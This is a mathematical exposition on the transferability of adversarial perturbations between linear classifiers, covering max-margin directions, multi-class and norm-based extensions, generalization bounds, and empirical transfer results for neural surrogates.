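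A vector w is the normal of some separator exactly when w·(x_i − x_j) > 0 for every positive x_i and negative x_j. The threshold can then be any number between the largest value of w·x on the negative inputs and the smallest on the positive ones. Any weighted sum u of the differences x_i − x_j, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, therefore satisfies w·u > 0 for every separator. These sums and the zero vector form a cone, and every nonzero vector in the cone is a shared direction when subtracted from positive inputs and added to negative ones.

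For a finite separable data set, the directions that work against every separator are exactly the nonzero vectors in the cone of differences x_i − x_j. Farkas' lemma, in the form that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives for finitely generated cones, rules out any others. It implies that if u lies outside the cone, some vector w has a negative dot product with u and a dot product of zero or more with every difference. Some of those dot products may be exactly zero, so w may not be a separator's normal. But adding a small enough positive multiple of a real separator's normal to w makes them all positive and keeps the dot product with u negative. The result is the normal of a separator on which u pushes inputs the wrong way.

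The difference between the two class means is always in this cone, because it is the average of all the differences x_i − x_j. Tramèr and colleagues study it as a perturbation that doesn't depend on the model, and note that moving inputs along it fools any linear classifier whose normal has a positive dot product with it. Every separator of the data meets this condition for the means of its training points. Classifiers that make mistakes may not meet it, but Tramèr and colleagues found that on handwritten 3s and 7s, any linear model that failed it had low accuracy. Their linear model was 98.2% accurate, and its normal had a cosine of 0.55 with the difference of means. Shifting each digit by a vector of length 4 along that difference cut the model's accuracy to 39%.

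The amount of data also affects transfer. Each new training point adds differences to the cone and constraints on the separators, so the cone can only widen and the set of possible normals can only shrink. In two dimensions, the angle covered by the cone and the angle covered by the separators' normals add up to 180 degrees. For the four toy points, the cone runs from (0, 1) to (1, 3) and is only about 18 degrees wide, while the normals range over about 162 degrees, which is why A and B could differ so much. Their normals lie outside the cone, whereas (0, 1) lies on its edge.

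If the set of normals shrinks until it fits inside the cone, every attack along one separator's normal works against every other separator. This can happen only if the training points vary in every direction of the input space. Suppose one pixel has the same value in every training image, and let e be the unit vector for that pixel. All the differences x_i − x_j are perpendicular to e, and so is w*. The vectors w* + 2e and w* − 2e therefore have the same dot products with the differences as w* does, so both are normals of separators. Their dot product with each other is 1 − 4 = −3, so an attack along either normal fails against the other separator. Adding more training images can't remove such pairs while the pixel stays constant.

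### A data set with three points

For example, suppose the points (0, 1) and (10, 1) have label +1, and (0, −1) has label −1. The positive hull is the horizontal segment between the two positive points, and the negative hull is a single point. The hulls are closest at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are 2 apart, so w* = (0, 1), the offset is 0 and γ* = 1.

Classifiers F and G are two other separators, both with offset 0. F has a normal along (1, 0.01), and G has a normal along (−0.05, 1). Both vectors are within about 0.1% of length 1, so we don't rescale them when computing the scores below.

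| Point | Label | Score from F | Score from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (10, 1) | +1 | 10.01 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |

F and G both classify all three points correctly. The dot product of their normals is −0.05 + 0.01 = −0.04, so the angle between the normals is slightly more than 90 degrees. The most efficient way to flip F's label for (0, 1) is to move the point against F's normal, which takes a distance of only about 0.01. But moving in that direction raises G's score, so it never flips G's label, however far the point moves. Moving against G's normal likewise raises F's score, so the most efficient attack on G doesn't work on F.

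The max-margin direction works against both F and G because its dot products with their normals, 0.01 and 1, are positive. If (0, 1) moves straight down by c, its score becomes 0.01(1 − c) on F and 1 − c on G, so both labels flip once c exceeds 1. The direction also works at (10, 1), but F's score falls so slowly that its label flips only after a distance of 1,001.

The differences between opposite-class points are (0, 2) and (10, 2), so the cone consists of all directions between vertical and (5, 1). F's normal is outside the cone because it is too close to horizontal, and G's is outside because it leans slightly left of vertical. Farkas' lemma requires this, since each normal fails against some separator. The difference of class means, (5, 1) − (0, −1) = (5, 2), does lie in the cone, and its dot products with the normals of F and G are 5.02 and 1.75. The max-margin separator's normal is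 also in the cone, as is the normal of the separator along (1, 1) with offset 0.

An attacker who knew both F and G could do much better than w* by using the bisector of their normals, which has a cosine of about 0.69 with each. But w* works against every separator of the data, including F and G, and finding it doesn't require any of their weights.

One more training point would rule out every conflict like this. Suppose that (10, −1) also has label +1. Its difference from (0, −1) is (10, 0), so a separator's normal must now have a positive first coordinate as well as a positive second one. G misclassifies the new point and drops out. Any two normals that remain have only positive coordinates, so their dot product is positive, and each one works against the other. (The max-margin direction changes too, because the new point brings the positive hull closer to (0, −1).)

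### More than two labels

Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers with more than two labels, which pick the label k with the highest score w_k·x + b_k. This includes softmax classifiers, because turning the scores into probabilities doesn't change which one is largest. Their Theorem 8 states that for each label k, there is a single vector that is an adversarial direction at every training point with that label, for every such classifier that labels the data correctly.

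Theorem 4 can't be applied to the score for label k alone, with label k as +1 and every other label as −1, because a correct multi-class classifier only has to give the correct label the highest score. All of its scores can be positive at every training point, in which case none of them separates one class from the rest.

Comparing two labels solves the problem. Pick any other label l and keep only the training points with label k or l. On those with label k,

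(w_k − w_l)·x + (b_k − b_l) > 0,

because label k has the highest score there. On those with label l, the same expression is negative. The vector w_k − w_l and the number b_k − b_l therefore define an ordinary separator of the two classes, whatever the classifier does with the remaining labels. Let w* now be the max-margin direction for these two classes alone. By Theorem 4, (w_k − w_l)·w* > 0 (the length of w_k − w_l doesn't affect the sign). Moving an input with label k along −w* lowers its score for k relative to its score for l, until l has the higher score of the two. From then on the classifier can't output k.

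It need not output l, however, because the same move may raise the score of a third label even more. Suppose that (0, 1) and (5, 1) have label k, (0, −1) has label l and (10, 0) has label m. The max-margin direction for k against l is again (0, 1). Consider the classifier with these scores at a point (s, t):

- label k: t
- label l: −t
- label m: 0.4s − t − 1

This classifier labels all four points correctly. Moving (5, 1) down by c makes the scores for k, l and m equal to 1 − c, c − 1 and c. The score for m exceeds the score for k once c is greater than 0.5, and it is always 1 higher than the score for l. So a direction built to push inputs from k towards l changes the output to m and never to l.

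Theorem 8 is therefore a result about untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. For a targeted attack to end at l, the score for l has to rise faster than every other score. The same reasoning would guarantee this for all correct classifiers if, for every other label j, the same direction lay in the cone of differences between points of class l and points of class j. With two labels there is only one such cone, which is never empty, but with more labels the cones may have no direction in common. In the four-point example, the cone for l against m contains only the direction (−10, −1), which lies outside the cone for l against k.

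## How large must the shared perturbation be?

In the three-point data set, the point (10, 1) lies about 10 from F's boundary, but it must move 1,001 along the max-margin direction before F's label flips. This is consistent with Theorem 4, which guarantees only that the cosine w·w* is positive. The shared perturbation is 1/(w·w*) times as long as the shortest perturbation that flips the label, so its length depends on how small the cosine can be.

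### A bound from the margin

In their Theorem 5, Charles and colleagues bound this cosine with the identity from the proof of Theorem 4:

w·w* = Σ α_i y_i (w·x_i + b).

If the separator h has margin γ_h, every y_i(w·x_i + b) is at least γ_h, so

w·w* ≥ γ_h Σ α_i.

Therefore, if h correctly labels an input at distance t from h's boundary, that label flips once c exceeds t/(γ_h Σ α_i), whether or not the input is a training point.

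Charles and colleagues leave the sum of the α_i in their formula, but it is simply 1/γ*. Lin, in *Machine Learning Foundations*, lists the optimality conditions of the hard-margin SVM. One of them, complementary slackness, allows α_i to be positive only for training points that lie exactly on the margin, at distance γ* from the max-margin boundary. Applying the identity to the max-margin separator itself then gives

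1 = w*·w* = γ* Σ α_i.

(This assumes that w* has length 1. In Cortes and Vapnik's form, where the optimal w has length 1/γ*, the weights sum to 1/γ*² instead.) Theorem 5 now becomes much easier to read:

- The cosine between w* and the normal of any separator h is at least γ_h/γ*.
- A correctly classified input at distance t from h's boundary flips once c exceeds tγ*/γ_h.

The convex hulls give the same result. Their nearest points, p and q, are 2γ* apart, and h's score falls from at least γ_h at p to at most −γ_h at q, so it falls by at least γ_h/γ* per unit of distance.

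If a separator has half the largest possible margin, its normal is within 60 degrees of w*, and the shared perturbation is at most twice as long as the shortest one. If its margin is a tenth of the largest, the angle can reach 84 degrees and the perturbation can be ten times as long as the shortest.

The bound also limits how badly two separators can conflict. The angle between the normals of separators h and g is at most the sum of their angles to w*, which is less than 90 degrees whenever

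γ_h² + γ_g² > γ*².

In that case the best attack on either separator also works against the other. This is true of any two separators whose margins both exceed 71% of the largest possible margin, γ*. In the toy data, A and B each have a margin of 0.6 and γ* is 1, so the bound allows an angle of up to 106 degrees between their normals, which is exactly the angle between them.

### The point nearest to the boundary

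Every separator has at least one training point at distance γ_h from its boundary. Setting t = γ_h cancels the separator's margin, so this point flips once c exceeds γ*. That is Corollary 6 of Charles and colleagues. (Whether a move of that length also changes the input's true class is a separate question.)

The corollary gives the same length for every separator, even one that passes very close to its training data. At (0, 1), the shared perturbation is 100 times as long as the shortest one that fools F, but it is no longer than the one needed to fool the max-margin separator.

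The corollary's bound is exact for F, because both points with positive α_i lie at distance γ_h from F's boundary. The bound is loose for G, whose nearest training point, (10, 1), is about 0.5 from the boundary and flips after a move of that length.

### One length for every separator and every point?

After Corollary 6, Charles and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for any separable data set S, there is a constant c_S such that −c_S yw* is an adversarial perturbation for every separator at every training point. They kept this claim in the 2019 conference version, but it is false. It also doesn't follow from Corollary 6, which covers only the nearest point to each separator's boundary.

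The three-point data set is a counterexample. Consider the separators with offset 0 and normals along (1, ε), for small positive ε. F is the case ε = 0.01. Before scaling the normal to length 1, the scores at (0, 1), (10, 1) and (0, −1) are ε, 10 + ε and −ε, so all these classifiers label the data correctly. Moving (10, 1) straight down by c lowers its score by only cε, so its label flips once

c > 1 + 10/ε.

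This is 1,001 for F and 10,001 for ε = 0.001. No constant works for every ε, although moving about 10 against the separator's own normal is always enough.

For a training point x_i with positive α_i, a constant does exist. The point flips by the time c reaches 1/α_i, however small h's margin is. This is because every term in the identity for w·w* is non-negative and each class contributes at least one positive term, so w·w* is larger than α_i t_i, where t_i is the distance from x_i to h's boundary. In the three-point data, (0, 1) and (0, −1) both have α_i = 1/2, so a move of 2, which takes each point to the other's position, always suffices. The point (10, 1) has α_i = 0, so its distance to the boundary gives no lower bound on w·w*.

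A single constant also works for all training points if we exclude separators with very small margins. Let L be the largest distance between two training points of opposite classes. The boundary of h passes between any such pair, so no training point is more than L from it. If γ_h is at least m, every training point flips once c exceeds Lγ*/m. In the three-point data, L is about 10.2, so a move of about 20.4 is enough against every separator with a margin of at least 0.5. The bound grows without limit as m approaches zero.

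Covering every separator and every training point with a single length requires a different direction. Let d be the difference between the class means, positive minus negative. For any separator with a normal of length 1,

w·d = (average distance of positive points to the boundary) + (average distance of negative points to the boundary).

If there are n₊ positive points, the first average is at least t_i/n₊ for each of them, and the second is positive. Subtracting n₊d therefore flips every positive training point on every separator. Similarly, if there are n₋ negative points, adding n₋d flips every negative training point on every separator. In the three-point data, d is (5, 2) and n₊ is 2, so subtracting (10, 4), a vector of length about 10.8, flips both (0, 1) and (10, 1) on every separator.

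So a universal perturbation for all separators exists, but it does not always lie along w*. The guarantee has little practical use on large data sets, because with 6,000 examples per class it allows a perturbation 6,000 times as long as the distance between the means.

### Why use the nearest points?

Each difference between a point of the positive hull and a point of the negative hull comes with its own guarantee. If p′ and q′ are any two such points, a separator's score falls by at least 2γ_h between them, so the cosine between its normal and p′ − q′ is at least

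2γ_h/‖p′ − q′‖.

The guaranteed cosine is largest when the points are as close as possible. In the three-point data, the class means are about 5.4 apart, so the formula guarantees a cosine of at least 0.37γ_h for their difference, compared with γ_h for w*.

The direction w* has a cosine of at least γ_h/γ* with the normal of every separator h. No direction can guarantee a larger multiple of γ_h, even one that isn't a difference between hull points. If a unit vector u has a cosine of at least kγ_h with the normal of every separator h, then its cosine with the max-margin separator's normal is at least kγ*. A cosine can't exceed 1, so k is at most 1/γ*.

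This makes w* the best choice when the guarantee is proportional to the margin, but another direction can have a better worst case over all separators. In the three-point data, the separators' normals range from (1, 0) to (−1, 5), excluding both endpoints. They all have a cosine above 0.55 with (1, 1), but their cosine with w* can be arbitrarily close to zero. However, (1, 1) has a cosine of only 0.71 with w*, the max-margin normal. An attacker should therefore prefer (1, 1) when expecting small margins and w* when expecting margins close to the maximum.

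### Limits on each pixel

So far, lengths have been Euclidean. Many attacks instead limit the perturbation's max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Charles and colleagues use this limit in their experiments but prove their theorems for Euclidean length.

Changing how we measure perturbations also changes how we measure weights. For any norm ‖v‖, the dual norm ‖w‖′ is the largest value of w·v over all v with ‖v‖ = 1. A perturbation v can therefore change the score by at most ‖w‖′‖v‖, and some perturbation of each length reaches that limit. It follows that the distance from x to the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm, is

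|w·x + b| / ‖w‖′.

*Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) derives an explicit formula for the nearest point on the boundary in any norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the max norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is how much the pixel-wise attack of Goodfellow and colleagues changes the score per unit of pixel change.

Yu (2021), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, proves that the largest margin is half the distance between the convex hulls in any norm, as long as we measure both in the same norm. The earlier argument then works unchanged. If we scale w so that ‖w‖′ = 1, scores are distances in the attacker's norm, and h's score falls by at least twice h's margin from one nearest hull point to the other. The rule c > tγ*/γ_h therefore still holds if we measure every length in the attacker's norm and the perturbation follows the line between those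 points.

However, the separator with the largest margin may depend on the norm used to measure the margin. Mangasarian (2003) explains in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming* that minimizing the sum of the absolute weights, instead of the Euclidean length of w, maximizes the margin in the max norm. This turns the SVM into a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

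Under a pixel-wise limit, the shared direction also no longer has to be parallel to the max-margin normal. At every pixel with a nonzero max-margin weight, the difference p − q between the nearest hull points must have the same sign as the weight, and the absolute value of p − q must be the largest it reaches at any pixel, whereas the weights themselves can have very different sizes.

An attack based on the signs of the SVM's weights is optimal against the SVM itself, but it may not transfer to other separators. Suppose the only training points are (1, 3), with label +1, and (−1, −3), with label −1. The Euclidean max-margin normal lies along (1, 3), so both of its signs are positive and the attack moves the positive point along (−1, −1). The separator with normal along (−2, 1) and offset 0 gives the two points scores of 1 and −1. Moving (1, 3) along (−1, −1) raises this score, so the attack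 never succeeds. Moving it straight toward (−1, −3) works, and the label flips once the larger of the two coordinate changes exceeds 3, which is half the distance between the points in the max norm.

The max norm can also leave the attacker a choice of nearest points. In the three-point data, every point (s, 1) with s between 0 and 2 is at max-norm distance 2 from (0, −1). Pairing any of these points with (0, −1) gives the same guarantee, but the direction depends on s. With s = 0 the direction is (0, 1), and flipping F's label at (10, 1) takes a change of 1,001. With s = 2 the direction is (1, 1), and flipping the label takes a change of about 9.9 to each coordinate. Changing the first coordinate by the same amount as the second does not increase the perturbation's max norm, which counts only the larger of the two changes.

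With n pixels, the largest margin in the max norm lies between γ*/√n and γ*, where γ* is the largest Euclidean margin. For MNIST digits (n = 784), the lower limit is γ*/28. The margin equals this lower limit when the nearest points in the Euclidean sense differ by the same amount in every pixel. A perturbation of considerable Euclidean length then changes each pixel only slightly.

### Why does the most robust separator give the shared direction?

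No perturbation shorter than γ* can change the max-margin separator's label on any training point. Every other separator changes its label on some training point after a perturbation shorter than γ*. Yet the normal of the most robust separator is also a direction that works against all the others, which seems paradoxical.

Yu's algebraic proof of the link between the margin and the hulls resolves the paradox. The proof can be read as a game in which a defender chooses a unit normal w and an attacker chooses one point from each hull. The defender tries to maximize the difference between the two points' scores, and the attacker tries to minimize it. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same whichever of them chooses first. The attacker's best choice is the nearest pair p and q, and the defender's best normal points straight from q to p. Finding the most robust separator is therefore the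 same problem as finding the nearest points of the two hulls.

Despite its large margin, the max-margin separator is as sensitive to movement along w* as any separator with a unit-length w can be. Its score falls by 1 per unit of distance in that direction. It is robust because the training points start at least γ* from the boundary. F's score falls only a hundredth as fast along w*, so a much larger shared perturbation is needed to make F misclassify (10, 1). But a move of slightly more than 0.01 against F's own normal makes it misclassify (0, 1).

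This trade-off is unavoidable for linear separators. Rearranging the cosine bound gives

γ_h ≤ γ*(w·w*).

A separator whose normal has a cosine of 0.1 with w* can thus have at most a tenth of the largest possible margin. Making the score fall more slowly along the shared direction leaves some training point more vulnerable to a perturbation in another direction.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, show that soft-margin SVMs also protect against perturbations along their own normals. In their model, an adversary can move the training points before the classifier's errors are added up, as long as the total length of all the moves is at most c. The loss at each point is its slack, the larger of 0 and 1 − y(w·x + b). For data that no linear classifier can separate, they prove that

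largest possible total slack = original total slack + c‖w‖.

Moving a point by a length δ raises its slack by at most δ‖w‖, so the adversary can add at most c‖w‖ in total. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget c to push one misclassified point along w, further onto the wrong side. That point's slack is already positive, so the full move adds to it. Choosing w and b to minimize the worst case is therefore the same as training a soft-margin SVM with a penalty on ‖w‖. Xu and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the usual penalty on ‖w‖² after a change in the constant that balances the slack against the penalty. If the budget is measured in another norm, the penalty uses the dual norm, so a max-norm budget leads to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

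The proof assumes that the data are not separable because it needs a misclassified point for every choice of w and b. On separable data, c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the extra slack. If c is smaller than γ*, any separator with a margin above c can avoid slack, because scaling up its w and b enough keeps every training point's score on the correct side and at least 1 in size, even after the adversary's moves. The worst-case problem then has many solutions, all with zero slack. As c approaches γ*, only separators with margins close to the maximum can still avoid slack.

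The adversary in this model is also weaker than one who uses a shared perturbation. Xu and colleagues limit the total length of all the moves to c, but moving each of the n training points by c requires a total of nc. They limit the total because protecting every point against its own move of length c can require a penalty n times as large, which they consider too cautious for ordinary noise. But an attacker who adds a shared perturbation of length c to every input exceeds that limit, so the smaller penalty does not cover the attack.

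## What if the classifiers saw different samples and make mistakes?

Theorem 4 and the length bounds that follow from it assume that every classifier labels one shared data set perfectly. A surrogate and its target rarely meet that condition, because they usually learn from different examples and both make mistakes. Adversarial examples can still transfer between them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, shows that two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of the handwritten 3s and 7s learned similar weights, and therefore had similar adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues cover this situation in their Theorem 7.

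### Theorem 7

Draw two samples S_1 and S_2, each with n labeled points, independently from the same distribution. Train a linear classifier h_1 on S_1 and another, h_2, on S_2. To keep the formulas short, the classifiers have no offset, so h_j computes the score w_j·x. Their weight vectors do not have length 1 here. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every input has length at most R.
- Both weight vectors have length at most B.
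- The two training runs are independent of each other.
- Each classifier is confidently right on most of its own sample: at least (1 − ρ)n points of S_j satisfy y(w_j·x) ≥ 1.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², some set S of points from the two samples has a max-margin direction w* for which −yw* is adversarial for both classifiers at every point of S. This set contains at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

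points of each sample.

A point with a score of at least 1 lies at least 1/B from the boundary, so BR is the radius of the data divided by that distance. Doubling a weight vector lets more points reach a score of 1, but it also doubles B. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

Charles and colleagues phrase the independence assumption in terms of each classifier's success on its own sample, but their proof needs h_1 to be independent of S_2, and h_2 of S_1. Training runs that share images violate this requirement, while runs that share only their random starting weights still meet it. The case where both classifiers learn from the same sample is easier. Each errs on at most ρn of the sample's points, so both are right on at least (1 − 2ρ)n of them, without any probabilistic argument.

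### The proof

The proof finds many points that both classifiers label correctly, then applies Theorem 4 to them. The hard part is showing that h_1, which did well on S_1, also does well on S_2.

A tiny change in the weights can change the number of errors a lot, because the count jumps when a point crosses the boundary. Charles and colleagues therefore use the ramp loss. With u = y(w·x), the ramp loss is 1 if u is negative, 1 − u if u is between 0 and 1, and 0 if u is above 1. It never changes by more than the score does. It equals 1 on every misclassified point, so the average ramp loss is never below the error rate. On S_j, the confident points have zero loss and the others have a loss of at most 1, so the average loss of h_j is at most ρ.

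The next step extends this average from the sample to the whole distribution. Training may have picked weights that suit the sample only by luck, and Rademacher complexity measures how well weights can fit the sample that way. Each of the n inputs x_i gets a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the expected maximum of the average of σ_i(w·x_i) over weight vectors w of length at most B. The best w points along the sum of the σ_i x_i, so the maximum is B/n times the length of that sum. Because the random signs make the inputs largely cancel, the squared length of the sum averages at most nR², so the complexity is at most BR/√n.

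A theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector of length at most B satisfies

expected loss ≤ average loss on the sample + 2BR/√n + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

The error rate of h_1 on new inputs is therefore at most

q = ρ + 2BR/√n + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

Since h_1 never saw S_2, the points of S_2 are n fresh test questions for it, and it should get at least (1 − q)n of them right on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits bad luck in independent trials. Here it implies that the number of correct answers falls more than √(n ln n) below its average with probability at most 1/n². The other classifier, h_2, is wrong on at most ρn points of S_2, because it trained on them. Removing the mistakes of both classifiers leaves at least

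(1 − q − ρ)n − √(n ln n)

points of S_2. With δ = 1/n², the logarithmic terms add up to less than 4√(n ln n), which gives the formula in the theorem. The same argument with the roles reversed applies to S_1.

Let S contain every point of the two samples that both classifiers label correctly. Both are separators of S, so Theorem 4 says that its max-margin direction works against both. (This requires S to contain points with each label, a condition that Charles and colleagues leave unstated.)

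The Rademacher bound and the Hoeffding bound can each fail on either sample, which gives four possible failures. Each has probability at most 1/n², so by the union bound, the probability that at least one occurs is at most 4/n².

As with Theorem 4, the result holds for any training method whose output meets the assumptions, here because the Rademacher bound covers all weight vectors of length at most B at once. A method that produces very long weight vectors or few confident points doesn't meet them. The SVM is used only at the end, to compute a direction from S.

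### How many points does it cover?

Suppose each sample has 10,000 points and ρ = 0.05. The first term of the formula is then 9,000 and the last is about 1,214. If BR = 10, the middle term is 2,000, so S contains at least about 5,786 points of each sample. If BR = 40, the middle term is 8,000 and the total is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Larger samples help, because only the first term grows in proportion to n:

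| Points in each sample | Guaranteed in S, BR = 10 | Guaranteed in S, BR = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,786 | none |
| 40,000 | 29,396 | 17,396 |
| 1,000,000 | 865,132 | 805,132 |

When the guarantee is empty, the Rademacher bound is too loose to show that the classifiers are accurate, but perturbations may still transfer. A test set can measure the classifiers' accuracy directly. If each classifier mislabels 5% of new inputs, both are right on at least 90% of them, whatever BR is, and a direction that works against both exists on all of those inputs.

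### What the theorem adds

Finding a shared direction for two linear classifiers is almost trivial. The bisector of their normals works unless the normals are exactly opposite, and without offsets they can't be opposite if both classifiers label even one input correctly. The bisector therefore covers all of S, so the max-margin direction isn't needed. Theorem 7 adds the size of S, which depends on the accuracy of the two classifiers.

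The argument extends to k classifiers with k samples. On any one sample, a classifier that trained on it loses at most ρn points, and each of the other k − 1 loses more because of the extra terms. All k classifiers are therefore right on at least

(1 − kρ)n − (k − 1)(2BR√n + 4√(n ln n))

points of each sample, with probability at least 1 − k²/n². With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, this is about 2,072 points for three classifiers and nothing for four.

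The theorem also doesn't give an attacker a practical method. S consists of the points that both classifiers get right, so computing its max-margin direction requires both samples and both classifiers' predictions. An attacker with all that could usually do better by attacking the target directly.

A simpler method, which needs no classifier, is to move positive inputs in the direction from a random positive example to a random negative one. This direction may be very inefficient, but it works against any linear target that labels both examples correctly. If the classes are balanced and the target has a 5% error rate, that happens with probability at least 90%.

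### Can the proof bound the length?

Theorem 7 does not limit how far an input must move. The margin bounds this distance for inputs in S, but S can include correctly classified points that lie very close to one classifier's boundary. That classifier then has a tiny margin on S, which makes the bound very large. Charles and colleagues call limiting the perturbation's size a natural extension of their work.

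A small change to the proof gives one. Use a steeper ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as u rises from 1/2 to 1, and let S contain only points on which both classifiers have a score of at least 1/2 on the correct side. The steeper ramp doubles the Rademacher term, so S now contains at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 4BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each sample, or about 3,786 in the example with BR = 10. In exchange, both classifiers have a margin of at least 1/(2B) on S. The largest possible margin on S is at most R, since no two inputs are more than 2R apart. The cosine between w* and either normal is therefore at least 1/(2BR), provided S contains both labels.

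With BR = 10, the shared perturbation is at most 20 times as long as the shortest one for each classifier. That limit is only a little below the typical factor of 28 for a random direction on handwritten digits, but far below the factor of nearly 400 on a large color photograph.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) also bounds the length of shared perturbations, and its result covers nonlinear classifiers. It assumes instead that a smooth function g generates the data from vectors of random Gaussian numbers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of these inputs, and each label covers at most a share 1/2 − δ. Choose a distance r, and let η be the largest change in the input that moving the Gaussian vector by r can cause. Then some perturbation of length at most η fools both classifiers on at least a share

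1 − √(π/2)·e^(−r²/2) − 2δ

of the inputs. For r = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is 73%. The term 2δ is the whole cost of fooling two classifiers instead of one. Unlike Theorem 7, the result allows a different perturbation for every input, so it does not give a shared direction. Whether η is small also depends on the generator.

### More than two labels

Theorem 9 of Charles and colleagues is the multi-class version, again without offsets. Like Theorem 8, it compares two labels, k and l. Here, n is the number of points in each sample with label k or l. The theorem assumes that every label's weight vector has length at most B. It also assumes that, on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of these points, each classifier chooses the correct label and gives k and l scores that differ by more than 1.

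The difference w_k − w_l then acts as an ordinary two-label classifier. Its length can be as large as 2B, which doubles the middle term. So with probability at least 1 − 4/n², there are a vector v and a set S with at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 4BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

of these points from each sample. At every point of S that h_j labels correctly, −v is an adversarial direction for h_j if the label is k, and v is one if the label is l. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, S contains at least about 3,786 points of each sample. For ten balanced labels, that requires a full sample of about 50,000.

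The condition "that h_j labels correctly" makes this result weaker than Theorem 7, where both classifiers label all of S correctly. Here S contains the points on which both classifiers rank k and l in the correct order, but a third label can still score highest. Suppose k is "4" and l is "7", and the other sample includes a picture of a 4 that h_1 scores 3 for "4", 1 for "7" and 5 for "9". The picture can belong to S because "4" scores higher than "7", but h_1 already labels it "9", so there is no correct label to flip.

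By assumption, h_j makes at most ρn such mistakes on its own sample, but Theorem 9 doesn't limit how many it makes on the other sample. In the worst case, the direction fools each classifier on most of its own training points in S, but each classifier labels few of the other's points correctly, so there are few correct labels to flip there. Measuring both classifiers' accuracy on a test set would again resolve this, because the conclusion of Theorem 7 holds wherever both are accurate.

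### Does a transferring attack generalize to new inputs?

Theorem 7 uses generalization to show that a shared direction exists. In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Farnia apply generalization to the success of the attack. They define an attack as a rule that assigns a perturbation to every labeled input. Its transfer score is the lowest average loss that any network in a class of target networks has under the attack. A high score means that every network in the class has a high average loss under the attack.

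The attacker can only compute this score on training examples. Wang and Farnia bound how much it can drop on new examples when the attack comes from a smooth surrogate network. For inputs of bounded length, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. It grows with the norms of the network's weight matrices, much as Charles and colleagues' bound grows with B. Wang and Farnia's bound guarantees that an attack that transfers on the training data will transfer about as well on new data, but it doesn't guarantee that any attack transfers.

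This led them to test whether surrogates that generalize better also produce better attacks. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate halves of each training set, as in Theorem 7. To improve generalization, they either capped how much each layer can stretch its input (spectral normalization) or stopped training when accuracy on held-out images peaked (early stopping). The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with AlexNet as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the target and an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. The accuracy gap is the surrogate's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. The transfer rate is the target's error rate on adversarial versions of images it had labeled correctly.

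| Change to the surrogate's training | Accuracy gap, before and after | Transfer rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 54.5 to 34.2 points | 10.5% to 16.2% |
| Early stopping | 57.9 to 6.1 points | 9.8% to 15.4% |

Both methods raised the transfer rate, and Wang and Farnia found the same pattern on other data sets and with other surrogates. But early stopping reduced the gap by more than twice as many points as spectral normalization, and transfer rose by about the same amount, so the gap alone can't explain the transfer rate. Both methods also change other properties of the surrogate, such as how smooth its output is, which may account for some of the gain. Wang and Farnia also cite work by Gubri and colleagues in which the surrogate with the best test accuracy did not give the highest transfer rate.

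### Does it generalize to new classifiers?

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how an adversarial example chosen to raise the average loss of N surrogate classifiers performs on a new classifier from the same distribution. This swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers in learning theory, which normally studies how a classifier chosen on a sample of inputs performs on a new input. The paper defines the example's transferability error as the difference between the expected loss it causes and the expected loss caused by the best example within the size limit.

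Their bound on this error has two parts. The first is four times a Rademacher complexity, computed over the surrogates instead of data points. The second also shrinks as N grows, but it is larger when the surrogates depend on one another, as they usually do when trained on similar data.

For linear classifiers, inputs and weight vectors can be swapped exactly, because the score w·x is symmetric in w and x. The random signs now cancel the N weight vectors instead of the inputs, so the complexity is at most BR/√N. With BR = 10 and a loss between 0 and 1, the first part of the bound falls below 1 only when the attacker has more than 1,600 surrogates. The largest ensembles in Yao and colleagues' experiments had 18, too few for the bound to predict the error well. The bound does support their advice to use many surrogates that are simple and not too dependent on each other. When they used small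 networks to attack a larger one, ResNet-18, adding surrogates consistently raised the success rate.

The assumption that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates is hard to defend in practice. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the target. Even if both learn from the same images, their architectures and training methods differ. Yao and colleagues outline an extension to such cases. Theorem 7 avoids the problem because it treats the inputs as random and allows the two linear classifiers to come from different training methods.

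The bound of Zheng and colleagues is the sum of the attack's loss on the surrogates, a penalty if that loss changes sharply when the surrogates' weights or the example change slightly, and a term for the discrepancy between the surrogates and the targets. An attacker can measure the loss on the surrogates but would need access to the targets to measure the discrepancy. Zheng and colleagues therefore try to reduce the discrepancy indirectly, by choosing surrogates with different weaknesses.

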